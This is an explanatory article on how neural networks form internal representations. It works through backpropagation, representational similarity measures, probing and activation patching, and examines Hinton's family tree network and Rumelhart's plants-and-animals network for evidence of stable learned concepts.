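# How neural networks learn to represent stimuli, and whether they learn stable concepts

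## Units, training signals and representational spaces

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units, and the weighted connections between them. People design the network's layout and choose its training examples, but training determines what the inner units respond to. Since the 1980s, researchers have examined the activity of these units to find out what a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes that early work in the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. A recurring question is whether a trained network has anything like concepts and, if so, how stable they are.

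### A layer of three units

Each unit has a numerical activity level. To compute it, the network multiplies the activity of each incoming unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function that maps it to a fixed range, often 0 to 1. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's activity and a negative weight lowers it. Units are arranged in layers. The experimenter sets the activity of the input layer, the output layer holds the network's answer, and one or more hidden layers lie in between. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, define hidden units as those whose correct states the task does not specify, although it does specify the correct state of every output unit.

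Suppose a network has three input units, one each for "dog", "cat" and "car", and a hidden layer of three units. To present the dog, the experimenter sets the dog unit to 1 and the other two to 0. If the weights from the dog unit to the three hidden units are 2, −1 and 0, the hidden units receive these values as their total inputs. The usual S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns them into activity levels of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.50, which form the dog's activation vector in this layer. If the cat's weights are 1, −1 and 0, and the car's are −2, 2 and 0, the cat produces (0.73, 0.27, 0.50) and the car (0.12, 0.88, 0.50).

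The weights start out small and random, and a training signal changes them. After each example, or each sweep through all the examples, a program measures the error, which is the difference between the network's output and the correct output. It then uses backpropagation, working backwards from the output layer to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the procedure, often thousands of times.

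This is enough to give the hidden layer a structure. Suppose the small network has a single output unit, which should be on for animals and off for the car. Early in training, the output is too low for both the dog and the cat, so each hidden unit receives a correction of the same sign for both, and its weights from the dog and cat input units move in the same direction. For the car, the correction has the opposite sign. In time, the dog and the cat produce similar hidden activity, although their input patterns share no active unit.

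Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network to detect whether an on-off pattern over six input units is symmetrical about its middle. No single input unit carries any evidence about symmetry, so direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task, and the network also had two hidden units. The experimenters did not specify the final arrangement of weights, which the network learned over 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit ended up with weights of equal size and opposite sign for inputs at mirrored positions. The inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore cancel out, so both hidden units stay off and the output unit comes on. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensures that no asymmetrical pattern cancels out.

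### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The input layer of the dog-cat-car network uses a local representation, with one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart grant that the local scheme is easier to understand and build. They argue for the distributed scheme partly because it generalises without an extra mechanism. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern overlaps with the chimpanzee pattern, the same changes make the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, further weight changes remove the link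 between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, but keep the link to the part that distinguishes chimpanzees.

In a local scheme, learning a new fact about chimpanzees does not change the gorilla unit unless activity can spread between related units. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that this spreading makes the distinction between local and distributed schemes less clear. In a distributed scheme, items share units, so a change made for one item disturbs unrelated ones. Hinton and colleagues propose to limit this interference by changing a very large number of weights very slightly, so that the small changes add up for the new pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones.

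### Activation vectors as points

An activation vector of three numbers gives the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distance works in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain regions like this, with one dimension for each neuron. A layer's representational space is the set of all vectors it can produce, and the representational geometry of a set of items is the pattern of distances and directions among their points. In the example above, the dog lies 0.15 from the cat and about 1.0 from the car, and the cat lies about 0.9 from the car. A table of such distances shows which distinctions between items the layer preserves.

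When an item produces a somewhat different vector on each occasion, researchers often use the average of its vectors, called the centroid, as its position. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) do this for the days of the week in language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text, by averaging over 36 questions about each day. Averaging removes incidental effects of wording, but it also removes any real variation between contexts, which is a drawback if that variation is in dispute.

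Hierarchical clustering turns distances into a tree. The procedure joins the two closest items, treats the pair as one item, and repeats until all the items are joined. Here the dog and the cat join first, at a distance of 0.15, and the car joins them at about 0.9. The method returns a tree for any set of points, even one without a tree-like structure. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods in brain imaging, accordingly describes cluster analysis as an exploratory tool.

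Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining spread, and so on. People usually plot the first two components as a two-dimensional picture. For the dog, the cat and the car, one direction, along which the first hidden unit's value falls as the second's rises, accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. The third hidden unit adds no variance because its value is 0.50 for all three.

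However, a feature can be important while explaining little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. A PCA plot showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. Failing to see a distinction in a plot is therefore weak evidence that the network does not make it.

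### Comparing two networks

The third unit of one network has no particular relation to the third unit of another, and the two networks may not even have equal numbers of units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced this problem when they wanted to compare computer models with brain recordings. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids it by comparing tables of distances instead of activation vectors. For two networks A and B and the same set of items,

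RSA(A, B) = ρ( d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j) ), taken over all pairs of items i < j,

where d_A(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in network A, and ρ is a correlation coefficient. A common choice is Spearman's, which replaces each distance by its rank before correlating, so that only the order of the distances counts. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose network A has two hidden units and places the dog at (0.10, 0.10), the cat at (0.16, 0.18), the car at (0.40, 0.50) and a lorry at (0.52, 0.66). Network B has three hidden units and places the same items at (0.9, 0.9, 0.2), (0.9, 0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.5). The coordinates have nothing obvious in common. The distances do:

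| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| car–lorry | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2 |
| cat–car | 0.40 | 0.86 | 3 |
| dog–car | 0.50 | 0.99 | 4 |
| cat–lorry | 0.60 | 1.04 | 5 |
| dog–lorry | 0.70 | 1.17 | 6 |

All six ranks agree, so ρ = 1. Had the fourth and fifth pairs changed places in B, ρ would have come to 0.94.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied centred kernel alignment (CKA) to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA compares tables of pairwise similarities by their values rather than their ranks, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Rotating all the points of one network together, or stretching them all by the same factor, doesn't change the score.

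Both measures have the same problem with variance. When Lampinen and colleagues applied RSA, a network that had learned both the easy and the hard task appeared very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not appear particularly similar to each other. A high score shows that two geometries agree in their most prominent features, but the networks may still compute different things.

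### Two kinds of context

Studies of learned concepts need to distinguish two kinds of context. A context cue is an input that specifies which question or rule applies, and it changes the correct answer for the same item. For "dog", the correct output is "bark" with a cue for "sound" and "four" with a cue for "number of legs". Processing context consists of the earlier or surrounding inputs that alter the activation vector an item produces, whether or not the correct answer changes. A network that reads sentences word by word may produce slightly different vectors for "dog" after "the sleeping" and after "the neighbour's", though the word means the same in both.

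One input can serve as both a stimulus and a cue, but the distinction matters when interpreting a change in an internal pattern. A new cue changes the question the network has to answer, so we would expect some of its internal activity to change. If the pattern for "dog" shifts while the question stays the same, there is more reason to ask whether the network has one concept of a dog or a family of related ones.

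### Whether the network uses what researchers find

To test whether a layer carries certain information, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the layer's activation vectors to predict, for example, whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and that probes could recover such properties well above chance even when the data contained them only as random noise. A probe can also detect a different property from the intended one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for the truth of statements that did badly on negated sentences, which suggests that they had detected something correlated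 with truth rather than truth itself.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the steps with two prompts for a language model to continue. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information about the landmark that the rest of the network uses. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copied a large model's internal state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changed from Rome to Paris.

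Patching can show that an activation is sufficient for a behaviour or necessary for it, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. For example, if a correct answer requires two components and both are corrupted, restoring one doesn't fix the answer, even though corrupting either one is enough to break it. Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing a prompt about the Louvre with one about the Colosseum can locate where the model represents the landmark, but not where it represents that the sentence is in English. The result may not hold for prompts unlike those in the experiment.

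### Learned concepts and their stability

Lampinen and his co-authors follow a pragmatic view from neuroscience that a pattern of activity is a representation to the extent that researchers can reliably read its content from it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. A working definition based on this view is that a network has learned a concept when training has given it an internal organisation that groups certain items together and apart from others, and its outputs depend on that grouping. This definition does not specify whether the items must share an identical pattern or only lie close together, or whether the concept must be a separable part of larger patterns. It is also neutral between theories of content, the philosophical accounts of what makes an internal state be about dogs, for example.

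Such a concept could be stable in three ways. The first is stability across contexts, meaning that in a network with fixed weights, "dog" keeps its activation vector, or at least its place among the other animals, when the surrounding inputs or the question change. The second is stability through training, meaning that what a network learned about dogs survives as its weights change to learn about something else. Hinton and colleagues were concerned with this second kind when they required that new items not wipe out old ones.

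Representations are stable between networks if two networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, arrive at the same arrangement. Kornblith and colleagues matched the corresponding layers of networks with different starting weights. When the training data also differed, only the early layers were similar.

Whether a representation is stable in one sense does not determine whether it is stable in others. A network might give "dog" the same vector in every sentence, but that vector might change in the next round of training. Two networks might represent animals with very similar geometry, even if both rearrange it whenever the question changes.

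## Hinton's family tree network

By the mid-1980s, researchers had shown many times that networks with distributed representations generalise sensibly, but in those demonstrations the experimenter had picked similar patterns for similar concepts. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted the network to find the patterns itself. He trained a network on facts about who is related to whom in two families, then examined what its hidden units had come to represent.

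### The facts and the layers

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has twelve members, and the two trees have the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the same position in the other family. On the English side, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret, Jennifer marries Charles, and neither couple has children. Colin's Italian counterpart is Alfonso, and Charlotte's is Sophia.

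A fact consists of a person, a relation and an answer, as in "Sophia, mother, Lucia". The two trees yield 104 facts with twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece). "Colin, aunt" counts as one fact although it has two correct answers, Margaret and Jennifer.

| Layer | Units | Input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the person, 12 for the relation | the experimenter |
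| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relation | the matching group of input units |
| Central | 12 | both groups of 6 |
| Penultimate | 6 | the central layer |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer | the penultimate layer |

The experimenter presents a question by switching on one person unit and one relation unit, so Colin's input is no more similar to Charlotte's than to Roberto's. Hinton chose this local coding to remove any clue to the features that the network would need. Since 24 people share six units in the second layer, the network cannot have a separate hidden unit for each person.

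The six person units receive no input from the relation units, so Colin produces the same six activity levels whether the relation is "aunt" or "father". The wiring guarantees this stability, whatever the network learns. Person and relation first combine in the central layer, where "Colin, aunt" and "Colin, father" can produce quite different vectors.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps. By the end, it raised every correct output unit above 0.8 and kept all the others below 0.2 for each training fact.

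### Deriving backpropagation from the squared error

Let w_ji be the weight from unit i to unit j, y_i the activity of unit i, and x_j the total input to unit j, so that

x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i and y_j = 1/(1 + e^−x_j).

If d_j is the desired activity of output unit j, the total error is half the squared difference between actual and desired activity, summed over all facts c and all output units:

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_j,c − d_j,c)².

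To reduce E, the program needs ∂E/∂w for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. For a single fact, the calculation begins at an output unit, where differentiating the square gives

∂E/∂y_j = y_j − d_j.

The slope of the S-shaped function is y_j(1 − y_j), so the effect of a change in the unit's total input is

∂E/∂x_j = (y_j − d_j) · y_j(1 − y_j).

The total input depends on the weight w_ji in proportion to the activity y_i that arrives through it. Hence

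∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j · y_i.

A hidden unit has no desired activity to compare with. It affects the error only through the units it feeds, so the program adds up those effects:

∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j · w_ji.

The program uses this value to repeat the same steps one layer down, and so on back to the input. If an output unit has activity 0.6 and its target is 1, then ∂E/∂x is −0.4 × 0.24 = −0.096, and for a weight that carries an activity of 0.5, ∂E/∂w is −0.048. The negative sign means that raising the weight lowers the error.

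Hinton added up these values over all 100 facts before changing anything, and then applied

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1),

where ε sets the step size and α carries over part of the previous change. He compares this to a ball rolling down the error surface through a liquid. For most of the training ε was 0.01 and α was 0.9. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, because two units with identical connections and weights would receive identical corrections and never come to differ. Rumelhart and colleagues add that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had discovered variants of the procedure independently.

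### Why items with the same answer move together

The sum for a hidden unit explains why the dog and the cat moved closer together in the dog-cat-car network. The sum uses the same outgoing weights for every item, and while all the weights are still small, the network's outputs are also nearly the same for every item. The correction therefore differs between items mainly because their correct outputs differ.

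A network with one hidden unit shows this in numbers. For simplicity, let its units pass on their total input unchanged, so that activity can be negative, and fix the weights from the hidden unit to the two output units at 0.5 and −0.5. Items A and B have the target (1, 0) and item C has the target (0, 1). If h is the hidden value of an item, the outputs are 0.5h and −0.5h, and

∂E/∂h = 0.5(0.5h − d_1) − 0.5(−0.5h − d_2) = 0.5h − 0.5(d_1 − d_2).

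With one input unit per item, h is simply the weight from that unit, so changing the weight changes h by the same amount. One step of size 0.5 gives:

| Item | Target | h before | ∂E/∂h | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.325 |
| B | (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.55 | 0.175 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

At the start, A and B are further from each other than either is from C. After one step, A and B are 0.15 apart, and C is 0.575 from A and 0.425 from B. Each further step multiplies the gap between A and B by 0.75. A and B both approach 1, and C approaches −1.

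The result also depends on the outgoing weights. If both weights were 0.5, the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same correction, and the three items would converge. If they were −0.5 and 0.5, the items would still separate, but A and B would move down and C would move up. Two networks can learn the same grouping with opposite activity values, which is one reason to compare networks by the distances between items.

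### What the person units came to encode

The argument applies directly to Colin and Charlotte, who have the same parents, uncles and aunts, but not to Colin and Alfonso, who share no correct answers. Yet Hinton found that the patterns of English people were very similar to those of their Italian counterparts. One of the six person units mainly separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality. Another unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input and output coding doesn't mark any of these features.

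Hinton explains the result by what he calls micro-inferences. For example, a central unit might turn on whenever the person is old and the relation, like "husband", links people of the same age. It can then help activate the outputs for old people. Such a unit is useful for many facts in both families, so the network uses its few units better than if it reserved one for each fact. To share the unit across families, the network must represent old English people and old Italian people similarly.

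None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The facts about Colin and Charlotte show how little the network needed it:

| Relation | Answer for Colin | Answer for Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| father | James | James |
| mother | Victoria | Victoria |
| uncle | Arthur, Charles | Arthur, Charles |
| aunt | Margaret, Jennifer | Margaret, Jennifer |
| brother | (no such fact) | Colin |
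| sister | Charlotte | (no such fact) |

A network could give both children an identical pattern and still get all of these facts right. The same is true of Christopher and Penelope, who have the same son and daughter. Each of the twelve relation words fixes the sex of the answer, and one of the six relation units did nothing but predict it. Hinton suggests that a relation like "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have pushed the network more strongly to encode the sex of the person in the question. He did not report training a network with that relation, so his explanation is probable but untested. It does fit the derivation above, in which a distinction that doesn't affect the error receives no systematic correction, so the learned features can leave out something as obvious to us as sex.

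Calling a unit a "generation unit" raises the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. Hinton proposes to avoid this question by specifying the set of people for whom the unit is active. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two groups, and learning is a search for divisions that help to express the regularities in the facts. There are about 8.4 million ways to divide 24 people in two, and the network has to find six that work well together. Hinton admits that clear-cut sets are an idealisation, since units can have intermediate activity. His generation unit, for example, sorts people into three levels.

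Hinton's training method also affects how readable the units are. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This weight decay makes the weights easier to interpret, but it sometimes splits a feature between two units at half strength, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight. A feature that seems to belong to one unit in one network could therefore be spread over two in another. Hinton did not compare the features from his two training runs.

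### Four unseen facts

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out, and repeated the training and testing from different random weights. One run got all four right and the other got three. An answer counted as right if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The *Nature* letter by Rumelhart and colleagues mentions only the network that got all four.

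The network answered seven of the eight test questions correctly, whereas guessing at random among 24 people would be right about once in 24 tries. It also could not have succeeded by learning which people tend to go together. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so direct correlations between input and output would have favored wrong answers.

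Two runs are weak evidence of how well the network generalises. Marcus (1998) says in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that both runs used the same 100 training facts, which means they also shared the same four test questions. Even if the eight tests had been independent, seven successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 47 to over 99 per cent for the true success rate. The network had also been trained on 96 per cent of the facts before it was tested.

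In all four test cases that Hinton shows, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. One would expect this if the network used much the same code for both families. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) says the network learned about the missing relations "arguably by analogy". Hinton reports no control network trained on one family alone, so it is hard to say how much the second family helped.

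Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, objects that the test was too easy. He distinguishes generalisation within the training space, where every feature of a new input has already occurred in training, from generalisation outside it. The four test facts were within the training space because they combined familiar people with familiar relations. People can apply "sister" or "uncle" to a family they have never met, but Hinton's network would need a new input unit for each new person. The formula for ∂E/∂w implies that if y_i is always 0, the error never changes the weights leading out of unit i. If the network had a spare input unit for a 25th person, training would change that unit's random weights only through weight decay, which would shrink them to about 5 per cent of their starting values after 1,500 sweeps.

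Hinton had a weaker kind of generalisation in mind. In his example, the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old. Its existing micro-inferences would then lead it to predict that her husband is old too. This requires some training on Jane, whereas Marcus objects that people need none to apply a kinship rule to her. The 1986 experiment tested neither case. Hinton also concedes that he knows of no general theory of how one should generalise from examples, and that he can only show sensible results in particular domains.

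### One person, several patterns

The six person units represent Colin when a question is about him. When he is the answer, the penultimate layer represents him with different units and weights. Hinton defends this arrangement at length. He assigns each role in a proposition its own group of units, so the same concept has quite different patterns in different roles. For example, John has one pattern as the agent in "John hit Mary" and another as the person divorced in "Mary divorced John".

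Hinton argues that storing several patterns for one concept, though seemingly wasteful, helps a network retrieve memories. To retrieve a proposition in which John is the agent, the network needs a cue that excludes other propositions that mention John. The combination of John and agent is such a cue, so it makes sense to have a pattern for it. He gives a similar example from reading, where calling up every word that contains c, i and p is an inefficient way to fill the blank in "c-ip". The cue has to combine each letter's identity with its position, and for this purpose a c in first place and a c in fourth place need not have anything in common.

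A system would still need a way to recognise that the two Johns are the same man. Hinton suggests adding a single canonical pattern for each concept and a mechanism that translates between it and the role-specific patterns. He had described such a mechanism in 1981, but the family tree network doesn't include one, so nothing inside it links Colin's input unit to his output unit. To find the father of Colin's mother, an experimenter would have to read off "Victoria" at the output and switch on her input unit by hand.

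By the working definition of a learned concept, the network has a concept of Colin in each role, because its answers depend on both patterns. Whether these are one concept depends on the translation between the two patterns, which Hinton left out. His position also conflicts with the requirement, later central to debates about compositional thought, that a constituent have the same representation wherever it occurs.

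### A vector for each person and a matrix for each relation

Hinton later returned to the family trees with Alberto Paccanaro in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*. They say that the 1986 network had trouble generalising when many facts were missing from the training set. Their method represents each person by a vector and each relation by a matrix. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "father" should give a point close to James's vector, and the system chooses the person nearest to that point.

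The obvious training signal is the squared distance between the computed point R·a and the vector b of the correct answer. But the system can reduce this distance to zero by shrinking every vector and matrix to zero, and in practice that is almost always what happens. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximise

G = Σ_c (1/k_c) log [ exp(−‖R·a − b‖²) / ( Σ_i exp(−‖R·a − v_i‖²) )^λ ],

where the inner sum runs over the vectors v_i of all people, and k_c is the number of correct answers to question c. The numerator rewards closeness to the right answer. The denominator penalises closeness to anyone, which keeps the vectors apart. During training λ falls from 1 towards 0, so that the penalty fades once the vectors have spread out.

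When a relation has several correct answers, λ must not fall all the way to zero. Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, but multiplying his vector by the matrix for "aunt" gives a single point, so the system could match both aunts exactly only by merging their vectors. As in the example with A, B and C, training pulls together items that the training signal does not distinguish.

With three-dimensional vectors, a flat plane separates the English from the Italians, and the third coordinate is almost a nationality feature. The system could generally complete all 112 triples even when 28 were left out of training. The count is 112, not 104, because each uncle and aunt is listed separately. This is much stronger evidence of generalisation than the 1986 test on four facts.

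Paccanaro and Hinton also argue that a proper test must include questions without an answer, such as who Christopher's father is, since his father isn't in the tree. There are 288 combinations of person and relation, and only 104 have an answer. The 1986 network received no feedback on the other 184. If it had given Colin and his sister Charlotte the same pattern, it would have named Colin as his own brother. The newer system has an extra "don't know" response, trained on some unanswerable questions, and it almost always gave that response when it should have.

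In this method, each person has one vector, used both in the question and as the answer, so the task doesn't require separate patterns for each role. The comparison can't show that one vector is better, because Paccanaro and Hinton also changed much else. Different starting points led to different solutions, but these almost always generalised equally well. Performance may therefore be more stable across networks than the arrangement of vectors that produces it.

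### Hinton on large language models

Hinton now presents his early work as the ancestor of current language models. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a keynote talk in which he described a "little language model" from 1985. It had about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, and it predicted the last word of a three-word string. The description fits the family tree network, which has 576 connections between its layers and whose examples, such as "Colin, aunt, Margaret", can be read as three-word strings.

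Hinton's small model united two theories of meaning, according to the abstract of his 2025 lecture on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. In one, the meaning of a word is a set of features, and in the other, it lies in the word's relations to other words. The network learned features for each word from its errors in predicting the next word, so the relations determined the features. Hinton had contrasted the same two theories in 1986. In the abstract, he also describes large language models as descendants of the small model and "by far the best model we have of how people understand language".

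The claim that large language models descend from Hinton's network is plausible, since they also turn words into vectors, let the vectors interact and learn from errors in prediction. One important difference is that Hinton's network worked out the meaning of each person's name separately. This was possible because no name in the two families is ambiguous. Hinton points out in a footnote to the 1986 paper that a system cannot do this with ambiguous words like "bank".

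Hinton said in his 2024 talk that he had introduced the family tree model as a theory of how people learn what words mean. But the 1986 paper contains no data on human learners, and it calls backpropagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks. People and the model might still represent words in the same way despite learning them differently, but the family tree experiment does not test that either.

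In *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, Marcus objects that similar outputs do not show that two systems work by similar means. He thinks a language model in effect memorises the internet, whereas a person builds a mental model from experience. He is writing mainly about consciousness and does not discuss the family tree network. His objection does not fully answer Hinton's account of that network, because Hinton looked inside it and found features that helped it answer questions it had not seen, which simple memorisation would not explain. The objection is stronger against the comparison with people, because Hinton offers no similar evidence about what happens inside them.

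## Rumelhart's network of plants and animals

In the late 1980s David Rumelhart, who co-wrote the *Nature* letter on backpropagation, simplified Hinton's family tree network and trained it on facts about plants and animals. He published the work in a book chapter in 1990 and, with Peter Todd, in an article in 1993. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) rebuilt the network as a model of how people acquire general knowledge and recorded what its hidden layers did during training.

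The facts come from an older model of memory by Ross Quillian, in which concepts form a tree. McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, describe how the tree stores a fact about all animals at "animal" and a fact about canaries alone at "canary". To find out whether a canary can move, a program looks at "canary" and then searches up the tree. This arrangement saves storage, and a new animal inherits everything that holds for animals in general. Rumelhart wanted to show that a network could learn the same facts and draw the same inferences without anyone building the tree into it.

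### One item under four relations

Each question consists of an item and a relation, and the correct output is every property that completes the sentence they begin. The items are pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon, and the relations are "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Every item and every relation has its own input unit, so the inputs for pine and oak are no more similar than the inputs for pine and salmon.

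The item units feed a layer of eight hidden units. Rogers and McClelland call it the Representation layer, but "item layer" is plainer, since only the items feed it. A later hidden layer combines the item layer's activity with input from the relation units. That layer feeds 36 output units, one for each property: 15 names, from "living thing" down to "canary", and 21 other properties such as "yellow", "fly" and "wings".

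Rogers and McClelland trained the network on all 32 combinations of item and relation, in a new random order on each sweep, and changed the weights after every question. After about 3,500 sweeps, every output unit was within 0.1 of its correct value. The correct outputs for three of the animals show how much the feedback for one item depends on the relation:

| Relation | Canary | Robin | Sunfish |
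|---|---|---|---|
| is a | living thing, animal, bird, canary | living thing, animal, bird, robin | living thing, animal, fish, sunfish |
| is | living, yellow | living, red | living, yellow |
| can | grow, move, fly, sing | grow, move, fly | grow, move, swim |
| has | skin, wings, feathers | skin, wings, feathers | skin, gills, scales |

The canary has the same correct output as the sunfish for the relation "is" and as the robin for "has", so no single arrangement of the three animals reflects both facts.

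### The item layer

As with Colin, the wiring ensures that the canary's vector in the item layer is the same for every relation. But training on each of the four relations adjusts the weights that produce the vector, so it has to work for all four. Across the four relations, the canary's correct outputs differ from the robin's in 5 places and from the sunfish's in 11. Training should therefore put the canary's vector closer to the robin's than to the sunfish's, and it does so in the trained network.

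The arrangement also depends on the mix of questions. Rogers and McClelland built a larger version with 21 items and, in one simulation, trained it for 500 sweeps on "is" questions alone. It then grouped the items mainly by colour, with the rose, the robin, the salmon and the maple (all red in this training set) on one branch of the cluster tree. After 500 more sweeps with every relation, the flowers were grouped together and the red group had split up.

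Giving each animal its own input unit does not guarantee it a distinct pattern either. In another simulation, Rogers and McClelland replaced the single cat with five cats that had identical properties, and the single dog with five dogs. The five cats ended up with nearly identical vectors, and so did Lassie and Laddie, the only two dogs with the same properties. The other dogs' vectors were further apart. The network did not have to output names in this simulation, so vectors can become nearly identical without a category label in the output.

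### The later hidden layer

The later hidden layer can group the same items differently under each relation. Each relation only adds a fixed amount to each hidden unit's total input, but this can switch off units that carry distinctions irrelevant to the relation. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the item layer for the canary and −1 for the robin. If the relation adds nothing, the S-shaped function gives activity levels of 0.73 and 0.27. If the relation adds −5, the levels are 0.02 and 0.002, and the unit no longer separates the two birds.

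Rogers and McClelland made two-dimensional plots of how the larger network represented 16 items, one for the item layer and one for each of two relations in the later hidden layer. Under "can", all the plants lay close together, because the only thing a plant can do in this training set is grow. Under "is", the trees spread out, and the canary was as close to the flowers as to the other birds, because the canary and the flowers are all "pretty". Under "has", the groups were much the same as in the item layer.

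They also tested how the network generalised, which is useful because a two-dimensional plot can mislead. They added an output unit for an invented property, "queem", and trained only the weights into that unit until it came on for the maple under one relation, such as "can". Then they presented the other items under the same relation. After 500 sweeps of background training, the property spread from the maple to all the plants, more or less regardless of the relation. After 2,500 sweeps, "can queem" still spread to all the plants, but "has a queem" spread only to the other trees, and "is queem" spread unevenly among the plants and reached some animals. The network had gradually learned which kinds of property go with which grouping.

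Rumelhart had already tested an item on which the network had not been trained. He kept the weights fixed and adjusted only the activity of the item layer, using the error on a single output, until the network answered "a sparrow is a" with "bird". The network then strongly activated "wings", "feathers" and "fly", and partly activated "red" and "sing", which each hold for only one of the two birds it was trained on. This is close to Hinton's example of Jane. It doesn't fully answer Marcus, because someone still has to find a pattern for the sparrow before the network can use what it learned about birds.

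Rogers and McClelland combined this method with a study of children by Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman. The children saw a new dinosaur that looked like a rhinoceros but shared its name with another dinosaur. They tended to infer its blood temperature from the shared name but relied more on its looks to infer its weight. The network was given a new animal with the looks of one familiar animal ("one ton", "warm blood") and the name of another ("ten tons", "cold blood"). The network's output was 0.82 for "cold blood" and 0.14 for "warm blood", and 0.61 for "one ton" and 0.31 for "ten tons". The new animal had one fixed vector in the item layer, but in the next layer it resembled a different neighbour under each relation. By the working definition of a learned concept, the network's concept is stable across contexts in the item layer and flexible in the next, and its answers depend on both layers.

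### Broad categories before narrow ones

Rogers and McClelland paused the training of the original eight-item network at intervals and recorded the item layer's vector for each item. After 50 sweeps, all eight vectors were nearly the same. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak clustered with the rose instead of the pine. By 150 sweeps, the items had grouped into pairs of trees, flowers, birds and fish. The items within each pair moved apart last. This sequence is called progressive differentiation, and psychologists have described a similar one in young children.

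The order depends on whether a property varies together with others. Wings, feathers and flying always occur together in this training set, whereas yellow items are spread across birds, fish and flowers. The network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, even though only two items have wings and three are yellow. Frequency could explain why the network learned "move", which applies to four items, before "fly", which applies to two, but it can't explain why it learned wings before yellow.

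While the four animals still have the same vector, a weight change that helps to turn on "move" for one of them helps for all four. A change that turns on "fly" for the robin is wrong for the salmon, so training on the salmon reverses it. The corrections for "move" accumulate, while those for "fly" mostly cancel. Once the weights towards "move" have grown, they carry more error back, because the error that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to its outgoing weights. That error pushes the animals further from the plants. The smaller differences between birds and fish begin to have an effect only after this.

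Properties that all items share, such as "grow", are the quickest to learn. They have almost no influence on the geometry because they push every item in the same direction.

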